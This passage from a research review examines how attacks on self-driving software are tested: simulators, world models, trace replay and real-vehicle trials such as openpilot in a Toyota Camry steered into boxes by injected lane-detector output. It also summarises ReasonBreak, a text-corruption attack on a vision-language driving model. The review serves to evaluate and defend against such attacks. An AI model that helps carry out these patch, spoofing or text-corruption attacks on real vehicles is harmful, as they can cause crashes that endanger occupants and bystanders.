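The team compared these scores with closed-loop results for 83 planners in nuPlan, a simulator that uses recorded traffic. The correlation was 0.89 for the two-stage test and 0.83 for a test with only the first stage. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path was almost uncorrelated with closed-loop performance. The two-stage test also needed about 13 decisions per scenario instead of 80.

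However, the planners in this comparison received the true positions of surrounding objects and a detailed map, not camera images, so the correlation supports the choice and weighting of positions but doesn't test the rendering. The correlation is also between two simulations, and the team does not claim that the scores predict real driving.

The method is poorly suited to the attacks discussed here. The road patch takes effect within about a second, but the software in this test receives no new image for four seconds. The team also discarded starting positions in which the car had already left the road or was driving in the wrong direction. This makes sense for comparing planners, but attackers try to put the car in such positions.

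*Off the Rails* (2026) uses data from NAVSIM, the benchmark to which pseudo-simulation belongs, in a simpler way. It tests patches against several planners with the open-loop PDM score from the first version of NAVSIM. The patches lowered one planner's score by at most 3.3% on average across many drives, although attacks that altered the images directly did substantial damage. The paper attributes the small effect to the constraints on the patches rather than to the planner's robustness.

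### Simulators that render the next image from a reconstruction

AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from NVIDIA, closes the loop at every step. According to NVIDIA, separate programs drive the car, render the images, control the other traffic, turn the planned path into commands and calculate the physics. *OpenLongTail* (2026), which uses AlpaSim to test driving models, explains that the simulator renders images from the Gaussians but uses a separate ground surface and map to detect collisions and departures from the road. A blurred kerb can therefore mislead the driving software without changing where the simulator places the edge of the road.

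AlpaSim came with about 900 reconstructed scenes of 20 seconds each. NVIDIA reports that adding its simulated drives to real-world evaluation reduced the variance of important measures by up to 83%, so researchers need fewer real drives for an equally precise estimate. This figure doesn't measure how closely the simulation matches real driving.

*Lao Siji* ran its adapted version of openpilot, the target of the road patch, in AlpaSim and two other reconstruction-based simulators, HUGSIM and Odyssey. AlpaSim supplied 10 images a second, half the rate openpilot receives on the road, and the other cars repeated their recorded movements. Repeating the road patch test in AlpaSim would combine real streets with full feedback, but it would first require a way to attach the patch to the reconstructed road. At 10 images a second, the attack would also have only about nine frames to work.

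*Cam2Sim* uses a conventional simulator for the road and parked cars, and splatting only for the camera images. Its first validation covered one street with three bends and no lane markings, which is enough to compare a simulated drive with the real one but not to judge how well the method works elsewhere.

### Simulators that generate the next image

A reconstruction can only show what the cameras recorded. A generative world model is a neural network trained on many hours of video to predict how a scene is likely to look next. Given the previous images and the car's new position, it produces a plausible new image, including parts of the street that no camera filmed.

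Goff and colleagues at comma.ai compared this approach with shifting recorded images. They trained one driving model in each type of simulator and a third only on recorded drives, without feedback. They then tested all three in MetaDrive, a conventional simulator:

| Training | Returned to a good lane position | Completed lane changes | Average path error on recorded drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
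| Shifted images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| World model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The model with the smallest error on recorded drives was by far the worst at driving, which is further evidence against open-loop scores. The two simulators were about equally good for training. The team released the models trained in them to openpilot users, who had the system switched on for 48% of the distance with one and 52% with the other. This shows that the models were useful, but not that either simulator would predict the effect of an attack.

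The team instructed the world model to show the car moving half a metre sideways over 25 steps, and used another network to estimate the movement in the generated video. Averaged over 1,500 runs, the video showed the car moving sideways, but by less than instructed. In an attack test, the driving software would therefore correct too little, and the attack would look stronger than it is. The images are also only 256 pixels wide. With a 60-degree field of view, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide would cover five or six pixels at a distance of 30 metres, too few to show a pattern on it.

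*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a larger world model that can replace the reconstruction in AlpaSim. It starts from one real image and a text description of the weather and lighting. For each new stretch of video, it also receives a simple drawing that shows the lane lines and boxes around other road users. It generates images 1,280 pixels wide and can add rain or snow that wasn't in the recording.

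The model generates 8 frames at a time for one camera, or 16 for four cameras. At 30 frames per second, the car follows a fixed path for 0.27 or 0.53 seconds at a time. At 45 miles per hour, it travels 5 or 11 metres before the software can respond to anything new. The software therefore makes only two to four decisions during a one-second attack on steering.

It is also unclear how a patch would stay intact in a generated video. The drawing contains lane lines and boxes but no surface patterns, so the patch would have to appear in the first image. The network would then have to copy it accurately from frame to frame, although it was trained to produce plausible streets rather than exact copies.

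*FlowSim* (2026) predicts the driving software's internal representation of the scene without generating images, in 0.04 to 0.06 seconds per step. This may be efficient for comparing planners, but an evaluator would have no image to place a patch on.

### Attacks tested in these simulators so far

*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) seems to describe the only published attack on driving software that has been tested in a closed loop built on reconstructed scenes. The attack targets two versions of Alpamayo, an NVIDIA model that takes camera images and text and produces a written explanation and a driving path. It corrupts the text, for example by scrambling words or changing capital letters, and leaves the camera images unchanged.

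The team ran 50 clips in AlpaSim and measured the car's distance from the recorded path with and without the corruption. They counted an attack as successful if the corruption increased that distance by more than a set amount over several consecutive steps. The attack succeeded in 72% of clips for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5. The rates were only 33.6% and 11.5% in open-loop tests, where the team could try many corruptions and keep the best. The paper treats the open-loop test as an upper limit on what an attacker could do, but feedback in closed-loop simulation can make small errors grow. The two tests also define success differently, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

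Random variation could account for some of the closed-loop successes. The definition subtracts the deviation of an unattacked run, but a second unattacked run might also stray further than the first. Reporting the share of clips in which this happens would make the 72% easier to interpret.

Other studies use "adversarial" to mean dangerous traffic. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tests two driving models against cars that cut in or brake suddenly in 500 segments from real drives. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) uses NeuroNCAP, a simulator that takes reconstructed scenes and inserts vehicles on dangerous paths. These tests measure how driving software handles hazards when its sensor data are correct, not how it handles false sensor data.

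Closed-loop patch studies still use conventional simulators. For instance, *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) used CARLA to test patches at a pedestrian crossing and on a highway against driving systems built on vision-language models, which process images and text together.

### Problems that remain

Rendered images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* lists blurred details, missing areas, ghost images and floating fragments among the faults of reconstructions. Even images rendered from the recorded positions are worse than real ones. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, a network's score for labelling roads, walkways and vehicles was 46.0 on real images and 37.6 on images rendered from the same positions. An attack test therefore needs a run without the attack in the same rendered scene,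 even if the car stays close to its recorded path.

World models can repair some of these faults. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* presents a version trained to turn flawed renders into cleaner images. This is risky for attack research because the model might remove an adversarial patch from a road sign as if it were another fault. Researchers would have to check that the repaired image still fools the detector about as often as a photograph of the printed patch does.

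Reconstruction can also smooth out fine patterns even without any repair. In its economical mode, *Instant NuRec* uses about 88,000 Gaussians for an image of 351,000 pixels, or about one for every four pixels. A pattern with details one pixel wide would lose most of its contrast. Yuan and Zhang add Gaussians to the patch, which addresses this loss in the patch but not in the ordinary sign or road around it.

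Reconstruction removes most sensor noise, because the noise differs randomly between photographs and a scene fitted to many photographs tends towards their average. *Instant NuRec* also estimates a colour correction for each camera, which accounts for differences in white balance and brightness. A simulator can restore these differences, but random noise needs a separate noise model. The pseudo-simulation team also removed recordings with water droplets or lens flare, as well as scenes that looked poor after reconstruction, so the remaining images are cleaner than those of ordinary driving.

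A test of FusionRipper would need realistic camera images, lidar scans rendered from the new position, and lidar matching with realistic uncertainty.

The car's motion still comes from a separate model. Pseudo-simulation uses the kinematic bicycle model, which has the errors that the Nissan Leaf tests revealed. Goff and colleagues' model includes delayed steering and wind, and they vary these effects during training. Their world model receives the car's position, not the steering command, so they can change the vehicle without retraining the network. But if the motion model is inaccurate, even a perfectly rendered road can show the car in a place it would never have reached.

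## Checking the results against real vehicles

Shifted recordings, virtual roads and reconstructed streets all depend on models, and only a comparison with a real vehicle can show how wrong those models are. Such comparisons are rare in research on attacks. The stop-sign study that found a correlation of 0.75 compared simulated detections with real ones, but its driving software never controlled the real car. Researchers without a test vehicle can use a weaker check, as the FusionRipper team did, by testing the attack with two methods and seeing whether the results agree.

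### When two methods agree

The reasoning behind this check has four steps:

1. A replay and a simulator both find that the attack works.
2. If the attack did not work on a real road, both methods must have made an error.
3. The errors of the two methods are independent, so it is unlikely that both occurred.
4. The attack therefore probably works on a real road.

A positive result in simulation adds less to a positive result from trace replay when the two methods make the same errors. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of working before anyone tests it. Each method recognizes a working attack 90% of the time and wrongly reports success for a harmless one 20% of the time. After one positive result, the probability that the attack works is 82%. A second positive result raises it to 95% if the methods' errors are independent, but only to 87% if the simulator repeats 60% of the replay's false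 alarms. If the two methods always make the same errors, the second result adds nothing.

For FusionRipper, the replay gave success rates above 90%, and the car crashed in both simulator runs. The two tests differed in some respects and shared others:

| Possible source of error | Replay | Simulator | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Recorded | Random errors added to laser points | No |
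| Car's motion | Two simple formulas | Physics engine | No |
| Other road users and obstacles | Left out | Simulated | No |
| Fusion algorithm and steering controller | Apollo 2.5 | Apollo 5.0 | Largely |
| False satellite positions | Inserted by software | Inserted by software | Yes |

The agreement between the replay and the simulator makes it less likely that the replay's crude motion formulas or the simulator's artificial noise caused the effect. It is good evidence that Apollo's controller turns a false position into a real deviation. It doesn't show that a transmitter could produce the required readings in a moving car, because this was an assumption in both tests, or that another company's localization software has the same weakness, because both versions of Apollo come from the same developer.

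The replay and the simulator may also have used the same attack settings. The replay used the setting that had worked best on that recording, and the team doesn't report a different one for the simulator. Two crashes are also a small sample, since an attack that worked only half the time would still cause two crashes in two runs a quarter of the time.

### Four ways of testing one small car

Two test methods can agree completely and both be wrong. Lambertenghi and colleagues found such a case in 2025, when they compared four ways of testing a model car about the size of a toy. It had a camera and a depth sensor, and drove on indoor tracks while cameras around the room measured its position. The four modes were:

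- **Software-in-the-loop:** the simulator generates the sensor data and moves a virtual car.
- **Vehicle-in-the-loop:** the real car drives on the real floor. The simulator copies its position and renders what it would see there, and the driving software receives only these rendered data.
- **Mixed reality:** the real car drives, and the simulator renders only selected objects, such as obstacles. A program inserts them into the data from the car's own sensors.
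- **Real world:** the real car drives among real obstacles, using its own sensors.

The team tested two driving systems in each mode. One was DAVE-2, which they had trained on real camera images from one of the rooms. The other was a modular program that found obstacles with the depth sensor and planned a path around them. Both ran on the same workstation throughout, so differences in computing hardware could not explain the results.

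The easy course had obstacles on straight sections, and the hard course had one on a bend and another just after it. A third course was in a room that DAVE-2 had not seen during training. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane:

| Course and driving system | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, DAVE-2 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
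| Easy, modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, DAVE-2 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, DAVE-2 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New room, modular | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the hard course, DAVE-2 failed every software-in-the-loop and vehicle-in-the-loop run, but never failed in reality. Both modes gave it rendered images, which differed from the real ones it had learned from. The vehicle-in-the-loop runs used a real car, but this did not help because the error came from the images. A researcher who used one mode to confirm the other would have wrongly expected DAVE-2 to fail in reality.

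If a course counts as failed when the car failed at least once, software-in-the-loop testing matched reality in three of the six combinations, all of them passes. It missed both real failures and produced one that did not happen in reality. Mixed-reality testing matched all six.

The team also measured how far each path strayed from the real car's using the Fréchet distance, the largest gap between two paths when their points are matched in order from start to finish. For DAVE-2 on the hard course, the distance was 3.25 metres in software-in-the-loop, 3.55 in vehicle-in-the-loop and 0.30 in mixed reality. For the modular program, the distances were 1.37, 1.49 and 0.84 metres respectively.

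Vehicle-in-the-loop testing almost eliminated the gap between the car's simulated and real motion. In sharp turns, for example, the average path difference fell from 0.38 to 0.01 metres. The gap is small almost by definition, because the real car does the driving and the simulator copies its position.

Mixed reality also brought the sensor data closer to real data. Structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images, rose from 0.21 to 0.93 for camera images with obstacles, and the average depth error fell from about 11 to 4 centimetres. Again, part of the improvement is automatic, because most of a mixed image is the real camera image.

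With so few runs, a difference as large as zero versus four failures in eight runs would occur about one time in thirteen even if the modular program had the same failure rate in simulation and reality. The team's runs with true obstacle positions are better evidence. They all succeeded in both simulation and reality, so the real failures must have come from perception.

The inserted objects were sometimes misplaced. With one obstacle 1.2 metres away, the virtual and real outlines overlapped by 90%, but with two obstacles at 1.6 metres, they overlapped by 29%. Misplacement could make an adversarial pattern less effective, though a misplaced obstacle may still make a car swerve.

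The team tested no attacks and did not assess whether the findings transfer to full-size cars. Their simulator's images were not photorealistic, which may have exaggerated the gap. They expect industrial simulators to have similar problems, though to a different degree.

### Real parts and real verdicts

In their 2026 mapping of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that a physical test is evidence only for the aspects and conditions that the researchers compared. A fixed recording, for example, can support a claim about image quality but not one about closed-loop driving.

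Nearly all of the studies, 222 of 235, report some kind of measurement or validation. What they measure varies:

| Type of measure | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data and perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour and path | 96 |
| Vehicle motion | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Of the 61 studies that combine at least two of these groups, nine combine at least three, and only three cover all four.

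The combination matters because a modelling error affects a test's verdict only if it changes what the driving software does and that change affects whether the car passes. Measuring image quality alone does not show whether either happens. Even a study with several measures may not trace one error through to the verdict, and the number of studies that do could not be determined from the mapping.

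Combining simulators does not solve the problem either. The mapping describes digital siblings, a method that combines predictions from more than one simulator. Its developers evaluated it against a digital twin of a small vehicle, which is itself a simulation. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, such results don't establish that simulators that agree with each other also agree with physical outcomes. They suggest that developers document the assumptions their tools share.

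They also call for collections of paired tests, in which the same software drives matching scenarios in simulation and reality. The report on each collection should give the number of cases that passed in both, failed in both, passed only in simulation, and passed only in reality. A single agreement rate would not show whether the simulator tends to produce false confidence or false alarms.

For research on attacks, each pair would need runs with and without the attack. Other researchers would also need the materials to repeat the comparison, but 188 of the 235 studies released no code, data or other materials.

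### The road patch in a Toyota Camry

Among the inventors of the two running examples, only those of the road patch used a real car. Sato and colleagues installed openpilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove it on a rarely used dead-end road at about 28 miles per hour, the lowest speed at which openpilot would engage. They placed cardboard boxes just outside the car's lane to represent a barrier or an oncoming vehicle.

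No patch lay on the road. The team had run the attack in the LGSVL simulator at the same speed and recorded the output of openpilot's lane detector. In the Camry, they replaced the detector's live output with this recording:

| Part of the test | Source |
|---|---|
| Road and boxes | Real |
| Patch | Absent |
| Output of the lane detector | Injected from the simulator run |
| openpilot's path planning and steering decisions | Real |
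| Steering hardware, tyres and car's motion | Real |
| Toyota's collision warning and emergency braking | Real |

The Camry hit the boxes in all 10 trials with the injected data, five times with its front and five times with its side. It never touched a box in 10 trials without the injected data. The ten collisions don't prove that the collision rate is 100%, because a car that collided 74% of the time would still produce this result about one time in twenty.

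The trials also tested safety systems that the team's simulation had left out. The lane departure warning did not respond, because it uses the same lane detector as the steering. The adaptive cruise control detected no vehicle ahead and did not slow down. Toyota's forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. By then the car, travelling at 28 miles per hour, was less than 6 metres from the boxes, too close to stop even if it had braked hard immediately.

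Automatic emergency braking never triggered to prevent the collisions. Sato and colleagues suggest, based on the car's manual, that Toyota designed the system to act only when a collision is extremely likely, which avoids unnecessary braking in ordinary traffic. The boxes may also have contributed, since cardboard reflects radar much more weakly than a metal vehicle does. The car might therefore have braked for a real truck.

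The low speed had mixed effects. The bicycle model predicts that if openpilot turns the steering wheel as fast as it can, the car takes about 37% longer to move a given distance sideways at 28 miles per hour than at 45. But a slower car needs less distance to stop.

The main limitation is that the injected data did not respond to the Camry's movement. If the real car drifted more slowly than the simulated one, it still received the detector output for the simulated car's position. The trials were therefore open loop at the lane detector, although the car physically moved. They also can't confirm the attack's success rate in the replay, because they were run on the assumption that the patch would fool the detector.

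Evidence for that assumption comes from the test with the printed patch on the miniature road, where openpilot's real camera did not move. Together, the tests covered printing, the camera, steering and the car's motion, but no real car drove towards a real patch. Sato and colleagues say they did not run that test because they had no access to a private site where they could place a patch, and because the minimum speed made it dangerous.

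A similar test would help with FusionRipper. Researchers could insert false positions into the software of a real car on a closed track, without transmitting any signal. Lidar matching would then have to work with the real view from outside the lane, which was missing from the replay. Only the signal transmission would remain untested. The FusionRipper paper cites earlier demonstrations of false satellite signals on real cars, including Teslas, which give some support to the assumption that an attacker could carry out this step.

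### Virtual objects in a real car's camera images

A car can react to a danger that exists only in its camera images. Shen, Chandaka and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-on-Wheels*, used this idea to test how driving software responds to pedestrians stepping into the road, without endangering anybody. Their test vehicle was a Polaris GEM e2, a two-seat electric car with a top speed of 25 miles per hour. The system works as follows:

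1. A stereo camera records an image and the distance to each visible surface. Satellite positioning and inertial sensors provide the camera's location.
2. A program places a virtual object, such as a pedestrian, at a fixed point in the real surroundings. It calculates the light and shadows from the weather, location and time of day.
3. The program hides any part of the object that lies behind something real and inserts the rest into the image.
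4. The driving software receives the altered image and controls the real car.

The system counts a collision when the car's outline overlaps a virtual object's outline. The car's motion is real, so the test needs no model of tyres or brakes.

The team compared a modular program with a network that had learned to brake from human drivers, in 40 variations of dangerous situations. The network hit pedestrians crossing the road in 87.5% of runs, and the modular program in 12.5%. But when an obstruction hid the pedestrians at first, the network collided in 58% of runs and the modular program in 96%. A human driver watching the altered images on a screen collided in 8% of those runs.

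In the real car, the network often braked too late, possibly because the delays differed from those in training. Sim-on-Wheels reports that this problem had rarely appeared in offline tests on recorded data.

To test how realistic the inserted objects were, the team replaced stationary virtual obstacles with real ones in the same positions. The modular program stopped without hitting either the virtual or the real obstacles, but the end points of the drives differed by 1.09 metres on average. This difference matters little if the car stops well before the obstacle, but it is larger than the sideways shift the road patch requires. The modular program drove at only 2 metres per second, so the comparison shows little about faster driving.

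The team could not make the same comparison for most of the dangerous situations, because it had used virtual pedestrians to avoid that danger. The evidence that the method matches reality therefore comes mostly from safer situations, where the method is needed least.

Inserting the objects also took 72 to 98 milliseconds of the total 388 to 455 millisecond delay between the camera and the car's controls. In that added time, a car travels less than 20 centimetres at 2 metres per second, but would travel 1.4 to 2 metres at 45 miles per hour.

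With this method, researchers could run the test that Sato and colleagues could not. A program could insert the patch into a real car's camera images on a closed track, and the view of the patch would change as the car drifted. The inserted pattern would need realistic blur and sensor noise, and researchers would still have to check it against a printed patch. Radar and lidar would not detect virtual objects in a camera image, so testing emergency braking like the Camry's would also require real obstacles.

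### From one car to another

openpilot is a product that people use in their own cars, so the Camry trials did involve commercial driving software. Sato and colleagues could not test Tesla's Autopilot or General Motors' Super Cruise in the same way, because those companies do not publish their code.

Tests on three versions of openpilot with different lane detectors give one indication of how well a patch might carry over to another system. Patches succeeded in at least 90% of the replayed scenarios on the version they were designed for, and in an average of 63% on the other versions. Another manufacturer's detector could differ more than these versions do, so the success rate on a different make of car may be lower than 63%.

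Results from a real test on a commercial car can also fail to carry over to another road. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent used white stickers to make Tesla's Autopilot follow a false lane on a stretch of road without lane lines. Sato and colleagues tested a stronger version of this attack on recorded roads that did have lane lines. They added a solid white line to each scenario, tried every combination of its end points on a grid, and kept the most successful one.

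When the area for the line was 36 metres long, the attack succeeded in 53.75% of the scenarios. When it was 12 metres long, the attack succeeded in 2.5%, and Tencent's stickers had covered less than 5 metres. The replay ran openpilot, not Autopilot, so the difference from Tencent's result could come from the software as well as the road. Separating the two effects would require testing the stickers on the same Tesla on a road with lane lines.
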